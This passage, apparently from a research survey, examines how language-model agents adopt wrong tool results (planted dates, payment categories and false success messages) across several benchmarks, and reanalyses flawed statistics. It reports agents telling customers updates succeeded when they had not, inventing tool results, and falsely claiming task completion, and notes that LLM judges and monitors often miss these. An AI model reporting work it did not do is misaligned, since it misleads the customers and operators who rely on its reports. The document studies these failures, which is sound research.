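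S₃ = 1 if the final answer was wrong, otherwise 0

Three language models compared the agent's answer with a reference and decided S₃ by majority vote. The main result was the probability that S₃ = 1 given that S₂ = 1, which is meant to measure how often an error that has taken effect reaches the answer. The error had a visible effect (S₂ = 1) in only 158 of the 1,350 runs on nine models, and the judges rejected the answer (S₃ = 1) in 123 of those, or 78%.

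### Recomputing the 62%

The judges were too strict, so the paper adjusted the 78% using 100 runs that a person had also labelled. The judges accepted 25 of the 100 answers and the person accepted 38. The person accepted 19 of the 75 answers the judges rejected (about 25%) and rejected 6 of the 25 the judges accepted (24%).

Let r be the share of answers that the judges reject. About 75% of those are really wrong, and so are 24% of the rest:

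calibrated rate = 0.75r + 0.24(1 − r) = 0.24 + 0.51r

For r = 123/158, the formula gives 0.64, slightly above the published 0.62. It does reproduce the published range for individual models, giving 0.46 for DeepSeek-V3 (r = 0.43) and 0.73 for GPT-4.1-nano (r = 0.97).

The formula's limits are a bigger concern than the second decimal place. A model's calibrated rate would be 0.24 if the judges accepted all its answers and 0.75 if they rejected them all, so no model can score outside that range. Calibration also halves the differences between models, reducing their spread from 54 points to 27, and it assumes that the judges make the same mistakes with every model. The 25% figure is uncertain too, because it rests on 75 answers. Its 95% interval runs from about 15% to 35%, which is enough on its own to move the overall rate anywhere between 0.56 and 0.71.

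The formula gives almost the same number for an agent that received no error. On clean runs, the judges accepted 24.4% of GPT-4o-mini's answers, so r = 0.756 and the calibrated rate is 0.63. After an injected error, they accepted 16.2%, which gives 0.67. This check is rough because all 100 labelled runs had injected errors, but it suggests that the swap added about 4 points to a failure rate already above 60%. The 62% can't be the share of answers that the swap made wrong.

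Gurram later read the scoring code and found a more basic fault. The second indicator mostly picked out runs in which the agent's own badly formed call had failed validation. In most of those runs, the swapped value never reached the tool. It appeared in 1.9% of the answers, compared with 22.1% where the changed call had run without an error. Because the 158 runs mostly contained the agent's own explicit errors, the three-stage analysis had not measured how a wrong value spreads, and Gurram dropped it.

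### Rejecting an error and recovering from it

The first version also used the indicators to measure two abilities separately. The rejection rate was the share of runs in which the injection did not apply. The paper took this to mean that the model had filtered out the bad parameter. The recovery rate was the share of runs with a visible effect that still ended in a correct answer. GPT-4o-mini had a rejection rate of 60% and a recovery rate of 15.6%.

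Across the nine models, the two rates were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation was 0.126, where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and −1 means one reverses the other. The first version concluded that rejection and recovery are independent, so improving a model at one would not improve it at the other.

Nine models are too few to establish that. With so few, only a correlation stronger than about 0.7 would be distinguishable from chance, which the paper lists as a limitation. An approximate 95% interval around 0.126 runs from −0.6 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be fairly strong in either direction, or absent. Some of the nine points are also very unreliable. Gemini-2.0-Flash's recovery rate of 50% comes from two runs, and GPT-4.1-nano's 2.9% is one recovery in 35 runs.

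Testing more models would not have fixed the comparison, because the rejection rate did not measure rejection. Gurram found that it depended almost entirely on whether the agent had made a tool call at all. Gemini-2.0-Flash seemed to reject 95% of the injected errors, but it usually wrote its tool call and its final answer in the same message, and the harness then ended the run before the call could execute. On the tasks that Gurram could check, it ran no tool in 94% of its clean runs, and in about half of them it asserted results that no tool had returned. An agent that never receives a wrong tool result can't adopt it, so the test rated Gemini-2.0-Flash the most resistant model. Gurram withdrew the claim along with the 62% figure.

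### The same tasks with and without the swap

The rewritten paper compares pairs of runs in which the same model attempts the same task, once cleanly and once with a wrong parameter in its first call. For each run, a program that doesn't use a language model checks which tools the agent called, which parameters the calls actually ran with, what state the run left behind, and whether the correct tool results support the values in the answer.

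This check replaces the judges because the reference texts described the task without giving the answer. If a reference said only that the agent should report the weather in London, no judge could tell whether "14 degrees" was the temperature in London or Manchester.

Across 1,085 pairs, agents failed 52.4% of the tasks in clean runs and 74.5% after the swap, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% interval 18.4 to 25.5). The table shows the results by model, and its last column counts only tasks the model had solved in the clean run.

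| Model | Failed, clean run | Failed, after the swap | Solved clean, lost after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | 67 of 82 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | 65 of 101 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 71 of 123 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | 56 of 116 |
| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% | 12 of 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | 13 of 58 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | 2 of 9 |

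GPT-4o-mini and Gemini look the most robust only because the wrong parameter never reached a tool in most of their runs with the swap. GPT-4o-mini executed no call in 95 of these 175 runs, and Gemini executed none in 165 of 175. In the 376 pairs where the agent ran at least one call after the swap and none failed validation, the failure rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents solved 277 of those tasks without the swap and failed 186 of those 277 (67.1%) with it. Gurram calls this comparison descriptive because the agent's behavior after the swap determines which pairs it includes.

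Across all the pairs, agents failed 286 tasks that they had solved in the clean run. In 157 of these, they never repeated the call with the right parameter. The others included 48 incomplete runs, 39 refusals and 27 cases in which the agent made up a result. The harness altered only the first call, so a second request for London would have returned London's weather. Very few agents made that request after noticing a wrong result.

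The check fails any run with a wrong parameter and no corrected call, whatever the answer says, so it arguably counts the injection itself as the agent's failure. In 135 of the 157 cases, though, the answer also contained values that the correct tool result did not support. Removing the other 22 cases would lower the overall effect only from 22 points to 20.

Chance accounts for some of the losses too. Gurram ran each task only once per condition, and in 47 pairs the agent failed the clean run but succeeded after the swap. Random differences must also have turned some successes into failures. The 22-point figure is calculated by subtracting those 47 pairs from the 286 losses, which adjusts for chance. The 67.1% still includes the chance losses, so it somewhat overstates the effect of the wrong parameter.

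Other ways of scoring the same runs could have hidden the effect. With language-model judges, the increase was 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. On a simple test for words shared with the reference, agents scored 3.2 points better after the swap, since an answer about the wrong city still contains many of the expected words. Gurram's program seems the most trustworthy of these, and its simulator reproduced all 10,396 logged tool results. But Gurram developed parts of it while looking at the same data, so an independent test would be useful.

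Checking the format of tool calls would not have stopped these errors either, because Manchester is a valid city. Gurram also tried a lightweight monitor that stops a run at the second tool error. It fired on 3.2% of 374 runs with a valid but wrong parameter and on 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the wrong parameter.

The newest of the seven models are the GPT-4.1 models of April 2025. The harness also did not show agents the format each tool expected. When Gurram exposed the formats in a repeat test, GPT-4o-mini's success on clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. A newer agent in a better harness would surely fail fewer clean runs. It is harder to guess how often it would question a wrong result, and a better harness could increase the damage because more of the corrupted calls would execute.

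### Why recovery was common in one experiment and rare in the other

The HotpotQA agents had all answered their question correctly before the experimenters intervened, while AgentProp-Bench included tasks that an agent would fail even without the swap. Gurram's pairs of clean and changed runs make it possible to correct for this difference. After the swap, agents succeeded in 25.5% of all pairs and in 44.6% of the pairs where the clean run had succeeded. Counting only the latter narrows the gap with the 87.5% on HotpotQA from 62 points to about 43. Where the changed call ran without an error, agents succeeded on only 32.9% of the tasks they had solved in the clean run, a gap of about 55 points.

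Later evidence probably explains part of the remaining difference. An agent that reads a false passage while answering a two-hop question usually has to search again anyway, and the later searches return correct results. If it searches for the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, rather than for Lucas by name, it may get the article on Spielberg and see the contradiction without having doubted the first passage. An agent that only needs London's weather has no reason to make a second call unless it already doubts the first result.

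*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It tested HotpotQA agents with tools that kept returning misleading evidence, so no later search could correct the error. These agents could do worse than a matched version that received no tool feedback, whereas agents with clean tools did better than that version. The agents included Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the difference from GPT-4.1's high recovery rate may also come from the model.

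The HotpotQA agents may also have known the answers. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, which is common training material for language models, and the dataset had been public for years before any of the tested models existed. A model that remembers where Spielberg was born can ignore the false passage and answer "Cincinnati". This counts as recovery in the experiment, even though the agent used no later evidence.

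Memorized answers could raise the overall score substantially. Suppose a model has memorized 70% of the answers and always keeps them. To reach 87.5% overall, it needs to recover on only 17.5 of the other 30 questions in every hundred, or 58%. Memorizing more answers could also explain some of GPT-4.1's advantage over Llama, even if GPT-4.1 is no better at belief revision.

A simple control for this would be to ask each question without tools, then report recovery separately for the questions the model got wrong. The abstract of *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* mentions no such control. AgentProp-Bench largely avoids the problem because its tools return simulated weather and invented patient records, which a model can't have learned in training. Gurram's program also accepts only values that the correct tool results support.

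A wrong tool result can still mislead an agent that knows the answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* measures this with the override rate, which is how often a corrupted result changes the agent's answer to questions it answers correctly without a tool. The models that Sun and colleagues gave a broken calculator deferred to it in the same way.

Newer evidence comes from mathematics, where a capable model can often work out the answer without the tool. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, solved every graded clean problem. When a tool returned plausible but false feedback, Haiku solved 21 of 29 and Sonnet 22 of 27. The experimenters conclude that the less capable model suffers substantially more, but Sonnet's success rate was 9 percentage points higher, and with so few problems the interval for that difference runs from about −13 to 31 points. The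 drop in each model's success rate is much clearer than the difference between the models.

In 213 of that experiment's 221 corrupted runs, the false feedback came on the first tool call. In the other 8, it came later. The agent never explicitly detected the error in those 8 runs but answered correctly every time. They cover only two problems, which is too few to tell whether an agent copes better with errors that come after it has done some of its own work.

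## Customer-service databases: when the contradicting record arrives

A customer-service agent can usually check a tool result, because a company's database holds several records that bear on the same fact. The agent can open a reservation again after changing it, or compare an order with the product catalogue. But the agent decides when to open the second record, and it may do so only after giving the customer a wrong answer. SSCBench, built by He and colleagues, measures this timing.

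They took their tasks from the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools that read or change the database. The agent must also follow a written policy. For example, it must describe a change and get the customer's consent before making it.

Mistakes in the calls that change the database do the most damage. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed runs on τ-bench and found that each additional deviation in such a call lowered the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. For an agent with a 50% chance of success, a 92% cut in the odds leaves a chance of about 7%.

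### Four moments in a run

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a flight from 20 May to 21 May. At step 5 the agent calls the update tool. The harness blocks the change but returns a success message. At step 6 the agent tells the customer that the flight has moved. At step 8 it opens the reservation to answer a question about baggage and finds the flight still listed on 20 May.

He and colleagues give each important moment a symbol:

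- T_F is the step at which the wrong result reaches the agent. Here it is step 5.
- T_S is the first dependent use, meaning the first later message, call or handoff that depends on the fact. It counts whether the agent has the fact right, has it wrong or expresses doubt about it. Here it is step 6.
- T_U is the first faulty reliance, meaning the first use that treats the wrong value, or something derived from it, as true. Here it is also step 6.
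- T_E is the step by which the agent's context contains enough trustworthy information to refute the wrong value. Here it is step 8.

In symbols, the two kinds of use are

T_S = min{t > T_F : step t uses the fact}

T_U = min{t > T_F : step t relies on the wrong value}

and so T_F < T_S ≤ T_U whenever all three exist. T_S and T_U differ if the agent first writes "the system reports that the change went through, but I will confirm it". That message uses the fact without relying on it. A run counts as adoption, written A = 1, if it contains at least one faulty reliance.

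The order of T_E and T_S then places each run in one of three conditions:

early: T_E < T_S

late: T_S < T_E < ∞

absent: T_E = ∞

The flight example is a late run. If the agent had opened the reservation at step 6 and written to the customer at step 7, the run would be classified as early, regardless of what it wrote. If it had never opened the reservation, the run would be classified as absent. He and colleagues compare T_E with T_S rather than T_U because an agent that resists the error has no T_U, and they wanted to classify those runs in the same way.

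The adoption rate (A = 1) alone shows only that the error spread. To claim that agents disregarded the evidence, an experimenter needs runs with both A = 1 and T_E < T_S. Many fault-injection tests report the adoption rate, which readers can easily mistake for the rate at which agents disregarded the evidence.

### What counts as counterevidence

An observation has to meet five conditions before He and colleagues accept it as counterevidence:

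- **Authority.** Its source must be at least as authoritative on the fact as the source of the error. The agent's own earlier statements never qualify.
- **Entity.** It must concern the same thing, so another reservation by the same customer doesn't help.
- **Scope.** It must concern the same state or request. A copy of the reservation from before the update can't show that the update failed, and neither can a copy from after some other change to the same flight.
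- **Independence.** It must rest on information that the harness did not alter to match the error.
- **Sufficiency.** Together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it must be enough to contradict the wrong value. Facts that only the experimenters can see don't count.

The benchmark includes only test cases with a known legal way to catch the error in time. Formally, there had to be some continuation ρ, using only the agent's normal tools and permissions, for which T_E < T_S < ∞. Each case has a recorded example. An agent could therefore have caught every error in the benchmark before using it, but it was not required to take that route in any given run.

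### The four planted errors

The table gives an invented example of each error.

| Error | Example | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier return date | A trip leaves on 20 May and returns on 27 May, but the tool gives the return as 18 May | The outbound date in the same record |
| Changed payment category | A customer paid with a gift card, but the tool gives the category as credit card | The payment identifier in the same record |
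| Wrong item option | A customer ordered a blue water bottle, but the order shows a black one | The product record, which lists the colour for each item number |
| False success | The tool confirms a flight change that never happened | A new look at the reservation |

For the return date, payment category and item option errors, the harness changes only what the tool returns, so the stored record stays correct. In the false-success case, the stored record is wrong from the customer's point of view because it lacks the change they asked for.

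Some records refute a wrong result only when the agent also knows another fact. A payment identifier may begin with "gift card", but He and colleagues do not accept a naming pattern as proof. The agent must have learned from the task or its tools what the identifier stands for. Similarly, a catalogue page that lists blue and black bottles does not refute the wrong result until the agent has matched the item number in the order to the blue one.

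### 120 cases and five models

For each error, He and colleagues screened candidate cases in a fixed order until 30 qualified, giving 120 cases in total. They tested DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, all current in 2026. Excluding tasks that a model had failed even without an error left 26 to 30 cases per airline error for each model, but only 18 to 22 for the item-options error.

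The two DeepSeek models and Luna ran each case three times, and Terra and Sonnet ran it once, for 1,191 runs in total. The main analysis uses only each model's first run of each case. The error reached the agent in 536 of these runs, and in 5 of them the agent never used the fact.

A largely automatic procedure located the four moments in each run. To check it, three reviewers labelled 120 runs independently, without knowing which model had produced them or what the procedure had found. A fourth person settled every disagreement, including two-to-one splits. Before that step, the reviewers already agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97 for adoption and 0.985 for the early, late and absent conditions (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

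The procedure matched the final human labels on adoption in 111 of the 120 runs, and on timing in 66 of the 70 where timing applied. About one adoption label in 13 was wrong in this sample. This error rate matters little when nearly every run in a large group gives the same result, but it could change the count in a group of 25 runs by a couple. The reviewers also checked all 96 item-option runs in the main analysis and found no disagreements beyond those in the sample.

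### When the contradiction is in the same record

For the return date and the payment category, the contradicting information arrived together with the error, so every run counted as early. In all 149 return-date runs, the models adopted the wrong date, even though it meant the return flight left before the outbound one.

However, the agents did not have the correct date, only two dates that could not both be right. Although He and colleagues treat the outbound date as the reliable one, an agent could reasonably wonder which was wrong. Either way, it should have raised the problem, for instance by asking the customer, instead of repeating the wrong date as fact. The 149 runs measure whether an agent notices an impossibility, which is harder than choosing between a right and a wrong value.

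Agents adopted the wrong payment category in 89 of 150 runs (59%). This error may have been easier to notice than the date error, because a payment identifier can include the name of the correct category, while an agent has to compare the dates to see that they conflict. This explanation is a guess, because the two errors also differ in how often an agent needs the fact and how the agent uses it.

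These results are the clearest evidence in the benchmark that having the counterevidence in context is not enough for an agent to correct an error. They do not show how agents treat a contradiction they have looked for, which is the situation with the other two errors.

### The item option and the product record

The agent handling the water bottle used the colour option in 91 runs. It opened the product record before doing so in 40 of them, afterwards in 49, and never in 2.

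He and colleagues then removed a set of control cases and the runs in which they could not tell whether the agent had adopted the error. The agent adopted the wrong option in 47 of the remaining 58 runs. It did so in 15 of 25 runs (60%) when the evidence came early and in 32 of 33 (97%) when it came late.

The late figure is unsurprising, since those agents had no contradicting record when they first needed the colour. The early figure is more interesting because most of those agents used the wrong option even though they had enough information to work out that the order was wrong.

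If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 37-point gap would be roughly 17 to 57 points. The true uncertainty is larger because the 30 items came from only 15 orders, and the five models worked on many of the same orders. Under a stricter rule for including cases, the counts fell to 6 of 13 and 16 of 16, but the gap remained.

The early and late groups also contain different mixes of models. Luna had the evidence early in 78% of its item-option runs, while the other models had it early in 26% to 53% of theirs. A model that looks up products before acting may also be better at comparing records, so some of the gap could come from differences between models rather than from timing.

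He and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the product record to agree with the false option and rerunning the two DeepSeek models on the same cases. The agents adopted the false option in all 25 cases, up from 22 with the true record. The true record therefore apparently protected them in three cases and made no difference to adoption in the other 22.

### An update that reports success but never happened

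The main analysis included 141 runs with the false success message. The agent adopted the message in 101 of them, usually by telling the customer that the change had gone through or acting as though it had. The agent had already seen the unchanged reservation in 17 of those 101 runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

The table shows how much this depended on the model. The counts are calculated from the percentages He and colleagues report, and for two models the totals leave one run uncertain.

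| Model | Runs | Evidence early | Evidence late | Evidence absent | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 18 or 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read the reservation back. Luna always read it before using the success message, and adopted the false claim once. Terra usually relied on the message first and read the reservation later. DeepSeek Flash read the reservation in time in 25 of its 30 runs, but still adopted the false claim in about half of those.

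Agents adopted the false message in every run where the contradicting record was late or absent. They also adopted it in 17 of the 57 runs (30%) where the record arrived early. The overall adoption rate of 72% therefore shows how far the false message spread, while the 30% rate shows how often agents adopted it despite having the refutation in time. The 30% rate mostly reflects DeepSeek Flash, which accounts for 13 or 14 of the 17 adoptions. Terra and Sonnet had three early runs between them, too few to draw any conclusion about how they handle timely evidence.

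The large difference in adoption rates between Luna (1 of 29) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (30 of 30) thus comes mainly from whether the agent looked up the contradicting record. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate doesn't show that it ignores contradictions, because its runs contained none.

### Removing the cue to read back

Luna's checking depended on the interface. He et al. ran matched tests on every model except Terra, with and without a cue that led agents to read the reservation back after an update.

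| 115 matched pairs | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reservation back at some point | 61 | 18 |
| Had the counterevidence before first use | 54 | 0 |
| Adopted the false success | 76 | 115 |

Without the cue, every agent adopted the false claim, including Luna in all its matched runs. Some agents opened the reservation later, but only after relying on the message.

This is one of the strongest results in the study because the same model attempted the same case in both versions, with one feature of the interface changed. It also suggests that tool designers could add such a cue as a safeguard without changing the model. But the cue only gets the agent to look. DeepSeek Flash had the cue in the main analysis and still repeated the false claim in about half the runs where it had looked in time.

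In another test, the experimenters changed the reservation record to agree with the false success message. With the two DeepSeek models, adoption rose from 47 of 56 runs to 56 of 56. The agents that had avoided the error did so because the record contradicted the message, not because they distrusted success messages in general.

### Why the transcript can look like good service

When the contradicting record never arrives, the transcript contains a polite request, a successful call and a confident reply. He et al. tried several automatic methods for finding adopted errors in their 120 hand-labelled runs. One was a version of AgentRx, a tool that uses a language model to diagnose failed agent runs, which was given a description of the planted error and its refutation. It found 93% of the adoptions when the contradicting record arrived early, 90% when it arrived late and 9% when it never arrived.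 It also wrongly reported adoption in 16 of the 30 runs it judged where the agent had received the error but not adopted it.

Agents also make false claims of success when nobody has planted an error. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 45% of failed runs on the airline tasks and 47% on the shop tasks, the agent ended by claiming to have completed something that the database showed it had not. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% to 79%.

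In a third domain, telecom support, the figure was only 3%. There, the simulated customer can check the system's state independently of the agent. This fits the read-back result, but the telecom tasks differ from the others in many ways, and Advani does not claim to have isolated the cause.

Advani also asked language models to judge whether each agent had finished its task. Their best score was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. The judges gave too much weight to a confident closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, so the transcripts contain some clues that a success is false.

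These false claims differ from adopted tool errors. In SSCBench, the tool returned a false message and the agent repeated it, whereas Advani's category includes agents that claimed a refund without ever requesting one. A company reading the transcript would face the same problem in both cases, and checking the database would expose the false claim in each.

### Single runs and small groups

He and colleagues call their comparisons between early, late and absent runs descriptive. The agent decides when to look, so the groups differ in more than timing. A careful agent may look early and also read closely, and a difficult conversation may both delay looking and make errors more likely. Inserting the true record at a randomly chosen step would separate the effect of timing from these other differences.

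The main analysis uses one run per model and case. In the cases repeated with three models, 11 of 89 model-case pairs changed condition between runs. This probably changes the totals little, but it makes the label on any one case less reliable.

The most important groups are the smallest. Only 25 runs are early runs for the item option, and only 17 are early adoptions of the false success message, most of which come from one model. The 141 false-success runs cover only 30 reservations, so they sample fewer situations than the number of runs suggests. These limits don't undermine the finding that agents frequently look too late or not at all, but they make it harder to estimate how often a given model disregards evidence it has seen.

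### Withdrawing a claim after making it

He and colleagues recorded whether each agent that adopted an error still asserted it at the end of the run. Of the 27 agents that saw the unchanged reservation only after relying on the success message, 26 had dropped the false claim by the end. Of the 17 that saw the reservation first and relied on the message anyway, 14 still asserted the false claim at the end.

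The 17 are the failures among 57 early runs, and the other 40 agents never adopted the claim. Leaving out those 40 makes late evidence look better relative to early evidence. Of all 57 early runs, 14 (25%) ended with the agent asserting something false, against 1 of 27 late runs (4%).

Even that comparison is mostly between models, because Terra supplied 20 of the 27 late runs and DeepSeek Flash supplied most of the early adoptions. The timing of the evidence may also matter. An agent that reads the unchanged reservation just after telling a customer the flight has moved sees a clear contradiction of its latest message, while an agent that has already overlooked the unchanged reservation may have no reason to open it again.

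Late evidence worked much less well for the item option, where 20 of the 32 late adopters still endorsed the wrong option at the end. The reservation plainly shows that a flight has not changed, but the agent can refute a colour from the catalogue only by matching the item number. That could explain the difference between the two errors, though the study did not test this.

A late correction comes after the first false statement, and the customer may have cancelled a hotel between step 6 and step 8. He et al. did not measure whether agents repaired the earlier effects, so the 26 late corrections can't be counted as completed tasks.

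### Doing the missing work

An agent that discovers a false success message still has to carry out the update. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured whether agents finished their tasks in this situation, using AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. They stopped an agent just after it wrote to the database and undid the write, but left the success message in the agent's history. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over.

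| What the message reported | Write missing | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% of tasks completed | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

When a write had not gone through, task completion was 17 points lower if the agent got a false success message than if it got an accurate failure message (95% interval 10 to 25 points). Agents that got the accurate message did nearly as well as agents whose write had worked, so most of the harm came from the false report, not from having to redo the write.

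After a success message, the agents repeated the request in 53% of runs when the write was missing, compared with 10% when it was present. This suggests that many of them discovered the missing write as they worked. The completion rate was still 28%, so this was often not enough, though Pakhomov and colleagues did not measure how much each repeated request contributed to the outcome.

A false failure message can lead the agent to repeat a write that already succeeded. In tasks where the write added a database row, Sonnet added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a correct success message. If the row records a payment, the agent pays twice. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, which may have encouraged more repetition than a plain error code would have.

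In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents relied on stored experience that described an outdated way of using a tool. After writing in the old way, agents failed in 183 of the 184 runs where they did not read the result back and succeeded in 94 of the 97 where they did. Agents chose for themselves whether to check, so the runs are not a controlled comparison, but the first write was wrong in both groups.

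### Replacing a wrong value that the agent has already saved

Pakhomov and colleagues also tested agents that inherited a wrong value in the database. On AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid such as a weekly meal plan, they collected 319 cases in which an agent had saved a wrong entry. Another model then continued from the same grid. The researchers scored the next few entries that were missing or wrong, which usually included the one the first agent got wrong.

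With the history unchanged, the new agents got 50% of those entries right. A note that identified the error and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, with most of the gain coming from the entry the note named. In a separate test, a note that identified the error without giving the correct value had no clear effect, which suggests that lacking the correct value hindered the agents at least as much as lacking a warning.

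The experimenters also rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. The score fell to 44%, below the score for the unchanged history. The correct value was in the agent's context, but in a step that appeared to be finished.

A customer-service agent could create the same situation for the next agent by writing a corrected summary without correcting the database. An agent that read "flight moved to 21 May" in the summary would have less reason to make the change than one that read the whole untidy exchange. The grid test is indirect evidence about tool errors, because the grid errors were the earlier agents' own mistakes rather than wrong tool results. It also tested only one kind of edit, not the summaries that real systems produce.

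### Finding out whether an action took effect

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studies the software that carries out an agent's actions. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Xu's system makes actions idempotent by giving each one a fixed identifier, which the receiving database checks before it carries out a request. If the agent's program crashes after sending a ticket update, it can send the update again without creating a second one.

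The harness interrupted actions at set points, such as after the database had changed but before the system had recorded the change. In 200 such crashes and repeated requests, three simpler systems each repeated the effect 117 times, and the full system never did. Xu also switched off reconciliation, the step that checks in the database whether the action took place. The system still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed change, it could not determine whether the change had happened. With reconciliation on, it could determine this every time.

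The result supports reading back as a safeguard separate from preventing duplicates. It doesn't show whether an agent would undo a wrong effect, because language models took no part in the recovery. Xu collected their proposed actions beforehand and replayed them in every test. The system also reconciled after a crash or a lost reply, when it knew the outcome was uncertain. A false success message doesn't give that signal, so this kind of system would also need to check writes reported as successful.

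Reconciliation also takes time. The system with all its safeguards handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, but Xu did not measure how much of the slowdown came from reconciliation.

In one task from *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 worked without such a system. It paid someone named Alex and received an error code, although the payment had gone through. On one attempt, the agent checked its past payments and did not pay again. On another, it repeated the payment before checking, and Alex received the money twice. The error code would have been the same if the payment had failed, so the agent could only find out whether to pay again by checking the record.

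### Effects that an agent can't reverse

Once an agent knows the true state, it may have to offset its earlier actions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists three options for an action whose outcome is unclear: issue it again, accept it as done, or compensate for it with another, such as a refund for a double payment. Compensation is often the only choice for effects outside the agent's own system. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found any kind of rollback, a simpler form of reversal, in only 27 of 435 works.

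In the water bottle example, a wrong database value can lead the agent to make a change it cannot reverse. Suppose the customer wants to exchange the blue bottle for a larger one in the same colour. The order tool gives the colour as black, so the agent proposes a large black bottle. The customer agrees without noticing, and the agent submits the exchange. It then opens the product record and finds that the original was blue.

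The policy that Yao and colleagues wrote for the shop allows only one exchange per delivered order. The exchange tool also rejects any order whose status is no longer "delivered", and the first exchange changed that status. The agent can admit the mistake and name the right colour, but it can't submit a second exchange. Its remaining option is to transfer the customer to a human.

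## E-commerce workflows: the same wrong value at the same point

In the customer-service tests, each agent reached the planted error by its own route, so two agents could encounter the same error after different conversations. The route can also determine whether an agent encounters the error at all. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, agents analysed small data tables through three harnesses, and the corrupted result reached them in 86% of runs with two harnesses but 74% with the third.

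RITE, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, removes this difference. Every agent starts with the same recorded history, which ends at the same value, and continues from there on its own. This makes it possible to compare ten models on the same error, and to compare each model's behavior after the wrong value with its behavior after the right one.

### Cutting a recorded workflow

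The recordings come from nine e-commerce workflows that ran on a company's internal platform. A workflow here is a fixed series of steps designed in advance, whereas an agent chooses each step as it goes. These workflows do jobs such as recommending products, writing a script for a live-stream host and working out what a viewer is interested in. Zhang and colleagues ran them on inputs from real usage logs, after disabling every step that would write data or send a message.

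They then searched each recording for a value that one tool produces and a later step uses, and that plausibly affects the result. They cut the recording at that value and made three versions of the history.

Their illustration of a silent error is a viewer who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The profile tool used to give this viewer's interest as "local sports". After an update that puts too much weight on the word "blockchain", it returns "blockchain". The three histories for such a viewer would look like this:

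| Version | What the agent reads about the viewer |
|---|---|
| Correct value | Interest: local sports |
| Silent error | Interest: blockchain |
| Explicit failure | An error message, and no interest |

The agent receives the history along with a request whose answer depends on the value, such as suggesting products for this viewer. It can then take up to 25 steps. If it repeats a call from the recording, it gets the recorded response, which is correct. Any other call goes to a live read-only tool.

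Each matched unit consists of three versions, so the 167 units make 501 instances. The wrong value appears in a tool's output in 147 units and in the arguments of a later call in the other 20. Before accepting a unit, Zhang and colleagues checked that the wrong value was plausible, that the explicit failure was unmistakable, that nothing in the request or history revealed the test, and that an answer based on the wrong value would differ from a correct one.

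### Success with the right value, the wrong value and no value

The ten models completed 71.6% to 82.7% of the tasks with the correct value, 50.7% to 56.4% with the explicit failure, and 27.7% to 40.3% with the silent error. In the table, "share kept" is a model's success rate with the silent error divided by its rate with the correct value.

| Model | Success, silent error | Success, explicit failure | Share kept | Noticed the silent error |
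|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 50.7% | 52.6% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | 52.6% | 50.7% | 28.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.2% | 55.5% | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.7% | 50.7% | 34.5% | 21.7% |
| Hy3 | 31.0% | 55.2% | 38.5% | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.7% | 53.3% | 39.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.0% | 54.3% | 39.6% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33.5% | 53.1% | 40.8% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0% | 53.4% | 42.9% | 21.1% |
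| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 56.4% | 38.5% | 20.8% |

Each model attempted each instance once, so each rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, and the order of the models in the middle of the table means little. The gap between silent error and explicit failure is much more reliable because it has the same direction in all ten models.

Averaged over the models, success was about 79% with the correct value, 54% with the explicit failure and 33% with the silent error. The explicit failure lowered success by about 25 points, even though the agent could see that something had broken and repeating the call once would have returned the value. Returning a plausible wrong value instead lowered it by another 21 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had the smallest gap between the two kinds of error, but partly because it handled explicit failures worse than most of the other models.

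### A strict judge and lenient readers

GLM-5, a language model, judged whether each answer succeeded. It accepted an answer only if the reference evidence, or something the agent had newly looked up, supported every claim the task depended on.

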